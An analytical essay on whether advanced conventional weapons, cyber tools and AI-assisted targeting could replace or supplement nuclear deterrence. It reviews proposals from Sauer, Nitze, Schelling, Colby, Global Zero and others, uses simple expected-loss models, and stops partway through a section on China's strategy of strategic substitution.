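Some critics of nuclear deterrence think conventional weapons could deter attack on their own, allowing states to dismantle their nuclear arsenals. The political scientist Tom Sauer makes the fullest recent case for this in *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024). He cites eminent American strategists going back to the early 1980s, but most of them wanted to add conventional weapons to the nuclear arsenal, and only one clearly came to want to give the arsenal up.

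### Supplement or replacement

In the early 1980s, NATO threatened nuclear escalation if its armies could not stop a Soviet invasion. In *Conventional Deterrence and Conventional Retaliation in Europe*, Huntington (1983) described a slow shift over 25 years from nuclear towards conventional deterrence. He wanted to take this shift further by preparing NATO's armies to counter-attack deep into Eastern Europe, because he thought only conventional retaliation was credible. His plan left NATO's nuclear weapons in place.

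Huntington later sat on the US government's Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, chaired by Fred Iklé and Albert Wohlstetter. Its report, *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988), predicted that precise conventional weapons would take over many missions once assigned to nuclear ones. The United States had already switched most of its anti-aircraft and anti-submarine weapons from nuclear to conventional, which helped cut the total explosive power of its arsenal to a quarter of the 1960 peak. But the commission proposed to supplement nuclear weapons with conventional ones rather than replace them entirely. It still wanted nuclear forces that could respond to a nuclear attack, and nuclear weapons in Europe to discourage an invader from massing its troops.

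William Perry, who later became defence secretary, wrote after the 1991 Gulf War that the new conventional weapons added "a powerful dimension" to America's ability to deter war.

Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator and nuclear hawk, changed his position during the 1990s. In *Is It Time to Junk the Nukes?* (The Washington Post, 1994), he proposed converting the main American deterrent from nuclear to conventional weapons, while keeping a secure nuclear force until other countries' weapons no longer posed a threat. A response published by the Naval Submarine League concluded that he was "not quite" telling the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. By 1999, in *A Threat Mostly To Ourselves*, he saw no compelling reason for the United States not to get rid of them unilaterally. He could think of no circumstances in which using them would be wise, even in retaliation for a nuclear attack.

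The position of Stephen Lukasik, a former director of DARPA, is less clear. His *Precision Technologies as Possible Alternatives to Nuclear Weapons* (2010) assessed whether precise conventional weapons could carry out the missions then assigned to nuclear ones. In the title of the version he published in a 2012 book, he asked "to what extent" they could substitute, which suggests that he saw substitution as a matter of degree.

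### Sauer's argument for full replacement

Sauer argues that nuclear forces are vulnerable because an attacker could jam or deceive warning systems, disrupt nuclear command and control by hacking or missile strikes, and perhaps use AI to find mobile launchers and submarines. A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons this way might fire them early, so he thinks nuclear deterrence is becoming more likely to fail.

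Conventional weapons have become much more effective. Sauer cites an estimate that an F-117 dropping a single 900-kilogram bomb in the 1980s could do the work of 95 F-105s in the Vietnam War or 4,500 B-17s in the Second World War, each dropping two bombs. He also quotes the arms control expert Nikolai Sokov, who thinks long-range precision weapons could severely damage a country's industry, transport and command systems as well as its armed forces. Sauer admits in a note that such weapons were easier to use against Iraq than they would be against Russia or China.

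He then argues that conventional weapons are more credible because leaders could use them. Using nuclear weapons would nearly always break humanitarian law, and using many of them could end civilisation, so a rival may doubt the threat. The conventional weapons of 1914 and 1939 were too weak to deter. He thinks fast, accurate missiles would fall between these extremes, powerful enough to deter and usable enough to be credible.

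As a last step, conventional missiles could replace nuclear weapons as the default deterrent, although Sauer (2025), in *The Ultimate Deterrent*, doesn't expect this soon. He thinks every nuclear-armed state would have to take part, and that the change would require intrusive inspections, sanctions for cheating, a reformed UN Security Council and better collective security. Arms control would also have to limit both the number and the quality of advanced conventional weapons during the transition, he argues.

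His claim about vulnerability is probably too strong for now, since large and varied nuclear forces are unlikely to face a reliable disarming strike soon. AI may also help hide them. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine".

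Even if Sauer is right about the technology, it would threaten conventional forces too. Missile launchers, airfields and drone depots are mostly easier to find than submarines, so anything that made nuclear submarines unsafe would also make their conventional replacements hard to protect.

### What a credible but smaller threat can deter

Sauer's point about credibility is stronger. A threat deters when the chance of retaliation times the damage, r × D, is greater than the attacker's prize, G. Suppose G is 10. Nuclear retaliation on behalf of an ally might cause damage of 1,000, but if the attacker thinks it is only 0.5 per cent likely, the expected loss is 5 and the threat fails. If conventional retaliation would cause damage of 50 and the attacker thinks it is 90 per cent likely, the expected loss is 45 and the threat succeeds.

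Now suppose the attacker values the prize at 60, perhaps because backing down would mean losing power at home. The conventional threat fails even if the attacker is sure the defender will carry it out. The nuclear threat works if the attacker sees more than a 6 per cent chance that the defender will carry it out. Conventional weapons could therefore be the better deterrent against limited aggression, but they would be weakest against a leader who wanted something badly enough to start a major war.

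Sauer notes that President Biden implied in October 2022 that the United States would respond with conventional weapons if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. This threat was probably more believable than a nuclear one. But the United States also had nuclear weapons to deter Russia from escalating further, so the episode is weak evidence of how a state without them would fare.

The attacker also decides how much damage it can bear, and may expect to repair much of it. Iran, for example, was still attacking ships and American forces months after the American air campaign began. A government that expects to survive the bombing may give D a much lower value than the defender does. It may also hope to shoot down the missiles or win the war before they do much harm. It is harder for leaders to hold such hopes about nuclear retaliation.

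The Gulf War impressed both Perry and Nitze, but it does not clearly support the case for conventional deterrence. Saddam Hussein stayed in Kuwait even after the United States had made clear that it would not let the invasion stand. The National Academies' *Contemporary Strategic Deterrence and Precision-Guided Munitions*, an appendix to a report on nuclear policy, suggests that he doubted either American resolve or America's ability to use its forces. The new weapons performed extremely well, but only after deterrence had failed. Nuclear weapons had not deterred him either, and the appendix concludes that the United States should have both nuclear and conventional weapons.

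### Would there be more wars?

If leaders find conventional weapons easier to use, they may use them more often. The British strategist Michael Quinlan preferred a world with nuclear weapons and no major war to one with major war and no nuclear weapons. Sauer calls this a false dichotomy because major wars, such as the one in Ukraine, also happen in a world with nuclear weapons. He argues that the damage from a conventional war would at least be limited, and that treaties could restrict conventional weapons.

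Their disagreement partly comes down to numbers that nobody knows. Let n be the yearly chance of nuclear war, N the harm it would do, and M the harm from a major conventional war. If replacement removed the risk of nuclear war but raised the yearly chance of a major conventional war by x, it would reduce the expected harm as long as

x × M < n × N

Suppose a nuclear war would be ten times as harmful as a major conventional one. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.2 per cent a year, replacement is worthwhile unless it adds more than 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major conventional war, or about one extra war every 50 years. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, which the record since 1949 doesn't rule out, the limit is about one extra war every ten years. On these assumptions, Sauer's side has a respectable case even if replacement makes war more common. The case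 is much weaker if abolishing nuclear weapons would not remove the risk of nuclear war.

### Mutually assured debilitation

*Imagining Deterrence Without Nuclear Weapons* (The Strategist, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2024) gives AI a central role in replacing nuclear deterrence. It proposes that states deter aggression by threatening a non-nuclear "disarming strike" on an enemy's leadership, communications, supply lines and main weapons. The strike would combine huge cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulse weapons (which burn out electronics) and conventional weapons.

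AI would pick out the targets from large amounts of sensor data and coordinate the timing. Swarms of drones and missiles might then disable the targets within minutes, killing far fewer people than a nuclear attack would. Each side would also hide drones that could survive an attack and retaliate when ordered. For defense, it would use AI to run a dense network of sensors and interceptors. If two rivals did all this, the result would be "mutually assured debilitation".

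The article acknowledges that hackers could corrupt such systems, that autonomous weapons could make unforeseen errors, and that states might start conflicts with less thought. The idea itself also has a problem. Mutual assured destruction is mutual because each side can destroy the other's cities but not the weapons that would retaliate. A disarming strike targets the leaders, communications and weapons that the victim would need to retaliate. The debilitation is therefore mutual only if the victim can still retaliate effectively, which would mean the strike had failed to disarm it.

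The hidden drones are meant to solve this, but an order to retaliate would have to get through a communications network that the enemy had just attacked. The alternative is to let the drones retaliate without an order, which would bring back the dangers of a "dead hand".

Each side in such a standoff could also have an incentive to strike first. Suppose each has 1,000 conventional missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 per cent of the other side's. The damage from conventional missiles is roughly proportional to how many arrive, so striking first would cut a side's loss from 100 units to about 20. It would therefore lower its expected loss by striking if it thought the rival was more than 20 per cent likely to be about to attack.

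If the same attack destroyed 80 per cent of 200 nuclear warheads, the remaining 40 could still wreck 40 cities. Striking first might cut the attacker's loss only from 100 to 95, so it would gain by doing so only if it were more than 95 per cent sure that the other side was about to attack. A conventional deterrent needs most of its weapons to survive a first strike, whereas a nuclear one needs only a few.

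Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, made a similar objection in *The Substitution Fallacy* (2010), arguing that conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones for attacking an enemy's forces but not for devastating retaliation. Strategists have traditionally thought retaliatory weapons stabilising and disarming weapons dangerous, so full substitution would remove the stabilising capability and keep the dangerous one.

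Colby wanted conventional weapons to take over more tasks, but he expected progress to slow because the remaining targets were the hardest. Many were buried too deep for conventional weapons to destroy, and American forces had failed badly at hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991. Snyder's calculations about silos have since weakened part of this argument, and AI may weaken the part about mobile launchers. But Colby also worried about stability, and that concern grows stronger as conventional weapons get better at destroying such targets.

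Supporters of replacement can fairly say that, without nuclear weapons, a mistaken pre-emptive attack would start a conventional war instead of a nuclear one. That is a large advantage, provided the war stays conventional.

### Weaker states and secret weapons

Nuclear weapons let a poor or small state deter a much stronger one. Pakistan cannot match India's conventional forces, and North Korea cannot match America's. If every state relied on precision missiles, satellites and AI instead, the richest states would have the best deterrents. In 1999, Nitze proposed that the United States use conventional weapons to destroy the nuclear weapons of "rogue states" pre-emptively if it had unambiguous signs that they meant to use them for "aggrandizement". A government that feared such an attack would have a strong reason to keep its nuclear weapons or build some.

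Cheap weapons narrow the gap, as Ukraine showed against Russia's bombers and Iran showed in the Strait of Hormuz. Sauer adds that a country wouldn't need many hypersonic missiles because they are hard to intercept. But he concedes that the same was true of nuclear weapons, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of them. Cheap weapons let weaker states inflict losses, but Russia and the United States have both gone on fighting after suffering them. Pakistan and Israel probably wouldn't accept such weapons as a substitute for nuclear weapons, which threaten an invader with ruin.

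AI capabilities would have the same weakness as cyber tools when used as deterrents, because showing them to a rival helps it counter them. A nuclear test proves that a bomb works without helping anyone stop it, but a state that demonstrated an AI system for finding hidden launchers would prompt its rival to change its decoys and routes. The Strategist suggests that AI would let states make credible threats without revealing everything. A state could perhaps reveal an older system while hiding its successor, but the rival would then have to guess how good the successor was. The threat would fail to deter a rival that guessed too low, and one that guessed too high might panic in a crisis.

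A secret advantage may also not last, since the rival will keep developing countermeasures. A leader who believed a disarming capability would work this year but not next would be under pressure to use it, and a deterrent that becomes less effective over time is a poor basis for long-term stability.

### Schelling's disarmed world

Even if states overcame all these problems and dismantled their last warheads, they would still know how to build more. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complained that supporters of abolition had hardly asked what would happen if a major war broke out in such a world. No state had nuclear weapons when the Second World War began in 1939, but the United States invented and used them during the war.

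Schelling thought "having the bomb" was best understood as a schedule showing how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. He compared this to Switzerland, which doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs. India, which had already built some, might need only a few weeks or less to do it again. Inspectors could not be sure of finding all the material, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. He believed that a responsible government would make sure it had some available for a crisis, and would have to assume that others had done the same.

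When war seemed likely, each government would therefore expect its rivals to start building bombs, and would start too. The first to finish could bomb the enemy's nuclear laboratories and stockpiles while demanding surrender. It could instead threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy let in teams to find and destroy its nuclear facilities, or try to kill the enemy's leaders. Schelling also saw a more hopeful possibility, in which rivals agreed to rearm together to small deterrent forces, under the same inspections that had verified their disarmament. But he thought governments would usually try to pre-empt each other instead, and that every crisis would become a nuclear one.

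Could strong conventional forces prevent this race? They could attack a state that tried to rearm, but only if they acted in time. Let T be the time a state needs to build its first usable bomb, d the time its rivals take to notice, and s the time they need to agree on an attack and carry it out. Enforcement can work only if

d + s < T

If a state needs 26 weeks to build a bomb, and the enforcers need eight weeks to detect the work and four more to attack, they have 14 weeks to spare. If the state has hidden plutonium and a trained team, it might need only four weeks, and the bomb would be ready eight weeks before the attack. Treaties could help, for instance by removing fissile material so that a bomb takes longer to build, and by improving inspections so that the work is detected sooner. But the enforcers would also have to find and destroy every site. If a state had ten secret sites and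 the enforcers had a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one independently, they would have only about a 35 per cent chance of destroying all ten.

Conventional superiority could set off a race to build nuclear weapons, because a state losing a conventional war would have the most reason to build them. Schelling asked whether a government would accept defeat without resorting to nuclear weapons, and whether a major country could keep conventional forces ready for every contingency without a nuclear backup.

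Precise conventional weapons make one part of his scenario worse. He imagined a state using its first bombs to destroy a rival's nuclear laboratories, but a state with accurate long-range missiles could attack the laboratories on the first day of a crisis, before anyone had built a bomb. Knowing this, even governments with no intention of rearming would have reason to bury or scatter their laboratories and materials, which would look a lot like cheating to inspectors.

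### The case that disarmament could hold

Schelling's scenario works only if a few bombs can coerce or defeat a major country. Drawing on Ward Wilson's work, Bollfrass (2009) argues in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that they can't, because nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, and destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but it did not defeat the Confederacy until it had surrounded the Confederate armies. If governments accepted this argument, they would have less reason to rearm and less reason to fear a rival that did.

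Bollfrass also thinks that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a bomb. He adds that states would not have disarmed without better relations between those two and a system for a swift conventional response to violations. Governments would still have plans to rearm, but they would weigh the consequences before carrying them out.

This usefully corrects Schelling, who moves quickly from having the first bombs to winning. But a government might give in to a threat against ten of its cities even if it didn't believe that ten bombs would defeat its army. A swift conventional response would also be far harder to organise against Russia, China or the United States than against a small country, because it would mean starting a war with a great power that might have a bomb within weeks. The better relations that made disarmament possible could also break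 down, and states would still know how to build bombs.

Schelling's comparison is outdated in another way. In 2009 he saw no sign of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers and didn't want to give up that calm for a tense disarmed world. Since then, China has been expanding its arsenal and Russia has lowered its stated threshold for nuclear use. The world with nuclear weapons has also become more tense, which makes abolition look better by comparison but harder to negotiate.

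Colby argues that if good relations came first, and states trusted one another enough to live without assured retaliation, they might not need powerful long-range conventional weapons either and could make do with purely defensive forces. Without that trust, better missiles would not persuade them to disarm. Missiles might still help persuade an undecided government. RUSI's *Reducing Global Reliance on Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that nuclear-armed states could phase out their reliance on nuclear weapons instead of rejecting them outright, but that their leaders would first have to believe they could be about as secure while relying on them less.

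## Combining a small nuclear force with conventional weapons

In a mixed posture, a small nuclear force deters nuclear attack and threats to the nation's survival, which conventional threats may be too weak to deter. Disruptive conventional capabilities deter all lesser attacks, from the seizure of an island to the bombing of power stations, because nuclear threats are hard to believe when little is at stake.

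In a mixed posture, conventional weapons take over some of the roles of nuclear weapons, and the state shrinks its nuclear force to match. Minimum deterrence means keeping the smallest nuclear force that could survive an attack and retaliate, but it doesn't specify what should deter smaller attacks. Full replacement eliminates nuclear weapons. A state can also add advanced conventional weapons to a large nuclear arsenal, as the American commission led by Iklé and Wohlstetter proposed in 1988, but its nuclear weapons then keep most of their earlier roles.

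A mixed posture combines two ideas from the 1950s, a small nuclear force and stronger conventional forces. *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how the US Navy and Army each challenged President Eisenhower's policy of massive nuclear retaliation. Navy leaders favoured "finite deterrence", a force of missile submarines just large enough to be sure of striking back. Army leaders argued that the country needed more conventional forces because nobody would believe a threat to start a suicidal nuclear war over a minor attack.

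Governments don't always explain how their nuclear and conventional forces fit together. The Federation of American Scientists noted that two American strategy documents from 2018, one on defence in general and one on nuclear forces, both described how to deter a nuclear-armed rival in a regional war. It complained that it was unclear how the two strategies related to each other.

### Adding two threats together

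Let p_c be the chance of a conventional reply, as the attacker sees it, and C_c the damage it would do. Let p_n and C_n be the same for a nuclear reply. If the attacker expects to gain G, the two threats together deter it when

p_c × C_c + p_n × C_n > G

Suppose an attacker values a limited attack at 10. It sees a 0.5 per cent chance of a nuclear reply that would do 1,000 in damage, an expected loss of 5, and a 70 per cent chance of a conventional reply that would do 12 in damage, an expected loss of 8.4. Neither threat alone would deter the attack, but together they bring the expected loss to 13.4, which is more than the attack is worth.

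The margin is small. If the attacker discounts the threat of a conventional reply by half, perhaps because it trusts its air defences, that threat contributes only 4.2. The total then falls to 9.2, which is too low to deter the attacker.

Now suppose an attack worth 100 would threaten the defender's survival, and the attacker thinks a nuclear reply is 90 per cent likely. The nuclear threat alone contributes 900, far more than the attack is worth. The conventional threat contributes 8.4, and would contribute only 12 even if the attacker were certain it would be carried out.

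Deterrence can fail between these two cases. Conquering a small ally might be worth 40 to the attacker without threatening the defender's survival. If the chance of a nuclear reply stays at 0.5 per cent, the attacker's expected loss is still only 13.4. To deter the attack, the defender would have to raise the damage from its conventional reply from 12 to more than 50, or persuade the attacker that the chance of a nuclear reply was above about 3.2 per cent.

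Peters and Glickman want more short- and medium-range nuclear weapons partly to fill such a gap. They think America's rivals may see an opportunity to attack before Western conventional rearmament matures in the mid-2030s. Readers who doubt that more small nuclear weapons would help can still accept the point about timing. A state that gave up nuclear weapons before it had the conventional forces to replace them would be weakest until those forces were ready.

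Adding the threats also assumes that neither affects the other, which is doubtful. A leader with good conventional options has less need for nuclear ones. If the attacker reasoned this way and cut its estimate of the chance of a nuclear reply from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the total would fall to 9.4 and the limited attack would be worthwhile. But conventional forces can also make nuclear threats more believable, which was one reason the United States stationed troops in Europe. If the prospect of fighting raised the estimate to 1 per cent, the total would be 18.4. It is hard to say in general which effect would be stronger.

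Conventional forces can also deter by denial, by making an attack less likely to succeed. If s is the chance that the attack succeeds, the attacker compares its expected losses with s × G instead of G. In the case where total expected losses fell to 9.2, a defence that cut the chance of success to 80 per cent would reduce the expected gain to 8, and the attacker would again expect to lose more than it gained.

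### Four American plans

The United States spreads its long-range nuclear weapons across a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. In 2012, a commission organised by Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, proposed dropping the land-based missiles. General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, chaired the commission, and his testimony appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Examining the Proper Size of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2013). The Cato paper proposed relying on submarines alone.

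Blair, Sleight and Foley (2018), in *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, designed a force with only five submarines, also for Global Zero. Cimbala and Korb (2023), in *Rethinking the US strategic triad*, considered putting conventional warheads on some or all of the land-based missiles.

| Plan | Nuclear force | Nuclear warheads | Conventional part | Rivals' nuclear weapons as targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
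| Global Zero commission | 10 submarines, 18 B-2 bombers | 720 for submarines, 180 for bombers | New intercontinental missile, other strike forces, missile defences | Yes |
| Friedman and colleagues | 12 submarines | Fewer than the nearly 1,600 then deployed | Cruise missiles, perhaps ballistic missiles on submarines | Possible, but seldom useful |
| Blair and colleagues | 5 submarines, 40 bombers in reserve | 640 on submarines, 450 in reserve | Conventional and cyber forces for 30 per cent of targets | No |
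| Cimbala and Korb, combined option | Submarines, bombers, 150 mobile missiles | Up to 300 on the mobile missiles, plus the rest | 150 missiles in silos | Conventional missiles mainly for hard targets outside Russia |

The Global Zero commission wanted the president to rely on conventional weapons during the 24 to 72 hours that nuclear forces would need to get ready to fire. The president could use missile defences, cyber operations and a conventional missile able to hit almost any target in the world within an hour. Only half of the 900 warheads would be deployed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Former STRATCOM Head Calls for Cuts*, 360 of the deployed warheads would be on submarines and 90 on bombers. The commissioners denied that this was minimum deterrence, because the force could still attack an enemy's nuclear weapons, leaders and war industry. They also wanted Russia to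 make equal cuts.

Blair and colleagues separated nuclear from conventional roles much more sharply, and gave nuclear weapons a narrower role than most versions of a mixed posture do. Under their plan, the United States would never use nuclear weapons first, so conventional forces would have to deter every non-nuclear attack, even one that threatened the country's survival. In retaliation, the United States would aim its nuclear weapons at government facilities and the economy, including refineries, power stations, banks and railways, rather than at nuclear forces. Government and economic targets don't have to be hit within minutes, so the president could wait.

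The plan has 445 targets. Blair and colleagues estimated that conventional or cyber weapons could disable 30 to 50 per cent of them, and used the lower figure to size the force. That leaves about 312 targets for nuclear weapons, fewer than the 384 warheads on the three submarines normally at sea.

The Cato paper cites an estimate that conventional weapons could destroy practically all the targets then assigned to American nuclear weapons in North Korea, Iran and Syria, but only 30 to 50 per cent of those in China and 10 to 30 per cent of those in Russia. A mixed force therefore can't divide targets between nuclear and conventional weapons in the same way for every rival. The paper also estimates that a submarine-only nuclear force would save roughly $20 billion a year, some of which could pay for conventional weapons.

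Sauer writes that Cimbala and Korb recommend converting the land-based missiles, but the two present conversion as one of four options, along with making the missiles mobile, defending their silos, and eliminating them. Even full conversion would leave the nuclear submarines and bombers, so it is closer to reducing a large arsenal than to building a small one.

The main drawback of conversion is that another country might assume an incoming converted missile was nuclear. The George W. Bush administration had also wanted conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles but put the idea on hold under pressure from Congress, partly because of this danger. Cimbala and Korb reply that the United States would probably not fire these missiles at Russia. They also ask whether there are enough suitable targets that cheaper weapons couldn't reach.

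### What has changed since these plans

None of the four plans depends on AI. Cimbala and Korb mention it among the technologies that might let non-nuclear weapons become the main means of deterrence by mid-century. More recently, Trinkunas and Lin argue that precise long-range weapons give leaders more ways to respond in a crisis without using nuclear weapons, and that AI might help leaders separate real signals from noise.

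AI could also reduce the number of nuclear weapons that the older plans require. If better targeting let conventional and cyber forces cover 50 per cent of the targets in Blair and colleagues' plan instead of 30 per cent, nuclear weapons would have to cover only about 223. Two submarines at sea, with 256 warheads between them, could do that, but a rival would then have only two submarines to find.

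Several American proposals from 2026 take the opposite approach. The Heritage Foundation (2026) points out that the United States now has to deter two nuclear peers with a force designed for one. It wants European allies to take the main responsibility for deterring a major conventional war, which would divide the work of deterrence between countries rather than between nuclear and conventional weapons.

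Ford (2026), a former American nonproliferation envoy, argues in *Requirements and Challenges for U.S. Theater Nuclear Capabilities* that replacing nuclear weapons with conventional ones "only goes so far". Ford's reasons are that China is rapidly narrowing the American lead in conventional forces, and that a rival losing a conventional war might use a few nuclear weapons to reverse the result.

China's progress is as much a reason to improve conventional forces as to add nuclear ones. The danger that a losing rival will use nuclear weapons is harder to address, because it grows when the conventional half of a mixed posture works. A rival that fired one small nuclear weapon at a warship might doubt that the United States would reply with missiles from a submarine. Blair and colleagues would use accurate conventional weapons for most of the jobs now given to low-yield nuclear ones. For that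 to deter, the harm from a conventional reply would have to outweigh what the rival gained by escaping defeat, which would be difficult if defeat would bring down its government.

Some of the older plans' assumptions are also out of date. The Global Zero commissioners thought that even if China built up its arsenal, it was unlikely to have many more than 250 to 300 warheads. It now has about 620. This growth supports a warning from Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official who testified against the plan, that opponents and threats change too quickly for anyone to know what a future deterrent will need.

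The mistake matters more if US nuclear weapons are meant to destroy Chinese nuclear weapons as well as ruin an attacker's economy and government, because the United States then needs more of them when China builds more. If they are meant only to ruin the attacker's economy and government, it doesn't. China's build-up therefore weakens the Global Zero plan much more than Blair and colleagues' plan, provided that the five submarines in Blair and colleagues' plan can survive.

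### When conventional strength threatens a rival's nuclear force

A rival can see some of a state's weapons but not which targets its planners have assigned to them. Missiles bought to hit bridges and airfields could also hit radars, bomber bases and silos. If the state had enough of these missiles to threaten most of the rival's silos, the rival would have a reason to adopt launch on warning. It might also build more nuclear weapons, even though the state had just cut its own nuclear force.

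The Global Zero plan has this problem. The commissioners wanted to reassure Russia that the United States could not destroy its leadership and command system in a surprise attack. Citing Russian sources, they estimated that such a strike would take about 300 warheads, so they limited the submarines on patrol to 270 warheads in total. But they also proposed a fast conventional missile with global range.

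If the United States built 50 of these, it would have 320 warheads available for a sudden attack, more than the limit the commissioners meant to respect. A conventional warhead is less effective than a nuclear one, especially against a deep bunker, but it could destroy a radar or an antenna. The commission also wanted conventional forces and missile interceptors on constant alert, and the interceptors might stop some of Russia's surviving missiles. By adding to the threat of a sudden attack, the conventional part of the plan undermined the nuclear part.

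Blair and colleagues avoided part of this problem by ruling out attacks on nuclear forces. But their targets include leadership facilities and communications, and they suggest that cyberattacks could disrupt an enemy's command systems early in a war. A rival might need those systems to order nuclear retaliation. If it lost contact with its submarines, a promise not to attack them would do little to reassure it.

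The problem is worst when the rival is weak. By the Cato paper's figures, the conventional weapons that could destroy 10 to 30 per cent of the relevant targets in Russia could destroy nearly all of those in North Korea. A discussion with Horowitz on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) covered how faster, "machine-speed" conflict is especially risky for states whose ability to retaliate is insecure. An American posture that Russia could tolerate might therefore frighten North Korea into keeping its missiles ready to fire.

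Weakening the conventional forces would ease this fear but would also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, the conventional reply had to contribute more than 5 to deter the limited attack. The state needs enough conventional power to inflict that loss, but not enough to disarm its rival. Against a small nuclear power, there may be no level that meets both conditions.

### The thin margin of a small nuclear force

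Blair and colleagues' force has very little margin for covering all 312 nuclear targets. If an enemy destroyed one of the three submarines at sea, the remaining 256 warheads would be too few. But deterrence by punishment doesn't require covering every target. A single submarine with 128 warheads could still do appalling damage, and an attacker would have to expect that.

The number of submarines matters more than the number of warheads. If a rival had an even chance of destroying each submarine, independently of the others, it would have a one in eight chance of destroying a force of three and a one in 64 chance of destroying the six that the Global Zero commission wanted at sea. A shared flaw in the submarines or their communications would raise both chances.

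Blair and colleagues therefore propose keeping 40 bombers in reserve, with their warheads in storage. The bombers would go on alert if a breakthrough in hunting submarines, or a fault such as a defective reactor design, cast doubt on the submarine fleet. Blair and colleagues accept that the United States might not detect an enemy breakthrough in time, and say this could justify keeping some bombers on alert in peacetime.

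The Cato paper argued, more optimistically, that American intelligence would probably notice such a breakthrough coming in time to restore the bombers or land-based missiles. As a cheaper precaution, the United States could keep a few nuclear cruise missiles or bombs in secret locations.

A small nuclear force needs its reserve from the start, because AI makes it less safe to count on having time to fix a weakness. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia class, the submarines on which Blair and colleagues' plan depends. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up research, a rival might find a weakness in the submarines much faster than the navy could fix it.

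Bombers are an imperfect reserve because they sit on a few airfields, where conventional weapons can reach them. General Norton Schwartz, then head of the US Air Force, defended land-based missiles because destroying them would take a large nuclear strike on hundreds of silos on American soil. Some analysts fear that without silos, tens of Russian warheads could disable the bomber bases, submarine ports and command systems. Cimbala and Korb reply that this could happen only in a surprise attack with no preceding crisis, since a crisis would send more submarines to sea and bombers into the air. This is a good answer for nuclear attacks, but a few dozen exposed sites are also within reach of conventional missiles and drones, which a rival might be more willing to use.

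The division of labour between conventional and nuclear weapons becomes unclear if a rival sinks a missile submarine with a conventional torpedo, which could count as either a lesser attack or a threat to national survival. Trinkunas and Lin warn that an attacker might expect its victim to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even if the attack had badly damaged its nuclear force. Russia could lose about ten bombers to Ukraine and still retaliate against anyone, but losing one submarine would matter far more to a state with only three at sea. That state would probably have to threaten a nuclear reply, which is the kind of threat a mixed posture is supposed to make unnecessary.

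### Designs that reduce the conflict

Limiting the range of conventional weapons can keep them from threatening an opponent's nuclear forces, if the geography is right. A missile that flies 300 kilometres can sink ships crossing a strait but can't reach silos 2,000 kilometres inland. Limiting range is less useful between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, where short-range weapons can reach bases with nuclear missions. It also fails if a country moves the weapons closer to their targets, as Ukraine did by hiding drones in trucks.

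Slow cruise missiles can wreck a port or a railway but usually give too much warning for a disarming strike. A conventional intercontinental missile is fast, has global range and looks like a nuclear one, so it is the hardest weapon in these plans to reconcile with a rival's security.

Ford's proposal has a similar defect. He wants nuclear warheads that crews can swap into ordinary precision missiles, and he considers it an advantage that leaders could hide the swap from the enemy. The enemy would then have to treat every missile of that type as possibly nuclear.

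Defensive weapons such as mines, anti-ship missiles and short-range air defences can stop an invasion without endangering distant nuclear forces. National missile defences are an exception, because they could weaken a rival's retaliation after a first strike. If the defender in the earlier example gave up conventional retaliation entirely, only the nuclear threat's contribution of 5 would remain, and its defences against invasion would have to keep the attacker's chance of success below 50 per cent.

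Submarines suit the nuclear force because they can survive an attack without launching on warning. This advantage shrinks if they also carry conventional missiles, an option that both the Cato paper and Cimbala and Korb raise. Firing a conventional missile could reveal the submarine's position and leave the target country unsure whether the missile was nuclear. Using separate submarines for nuclear and conventional missiles would cost more but avoid these problems.

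A state can also declare that it won't attack nuclear forces, as Blair and colleagues propose. Such a promise is easy to make and to break in a war, so a rival will look for evidence in the state's weapons. Cimbala and Korb mention that arms control agreements could provide some by counting every weapon on an intercontinental launcher as nuclear. Under a fixed ceiling, each conventional warhead on such a missile would take the place of a nuclear one, which would discourage a state from building enough conventional warheads to threaten a disarming strike.

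## Mixed postures in China, the United States, South Korea and Europe

The United States hasn't adopted any of the four American plans, but several governments have combined nuclear and conventional forces in their own ways. From the late 1990s until about 2019, China came closest to a mixed posture. It kept a small nuclear force for retaliation and relied on other weapons for almost everything else.

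### China's substitutes for nuclear threats

A nuclear-armed state that wants to put military pressure on another has to avoid setting off a nuclear war. States have usually handled this by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, as NATO did in the Cold War, or by building conventional forces strong enough to win outright. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the political scientist Fiona Cunningham draws on hundreds of Chinese-language sources and on interviews in China to argue that China did neither. Under the approach she calls strategic substitution, China would escalate a war with cyberattacks, attacks on satellites and precise conventional missiles, and leave the United States to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first.

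These weapons have different roles. According to Synergy's *Book Talk*, an account of a lecture Cunningham gave in January 2026, cyber operations would disrupt an enemy's command and information systems. Counterspace weapons threaten the satellites that armed forces need for navigation, intelligence and communication. Accurate conventional missile strikes put pressure on an enemy without nuclear destruction. The nuclear force is for retaliation, since China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

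Two crises with the United States led China to develop these weapons. In 1995 and 1996, China tried to intimidate Taiwan, and Washington sent aircraft carriers to the area. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but Beijing believed it was deliberate. Cunningham says each crisis exposed a "leverage deficit", meaning China's leaders found they had too little to threaten the United States with.

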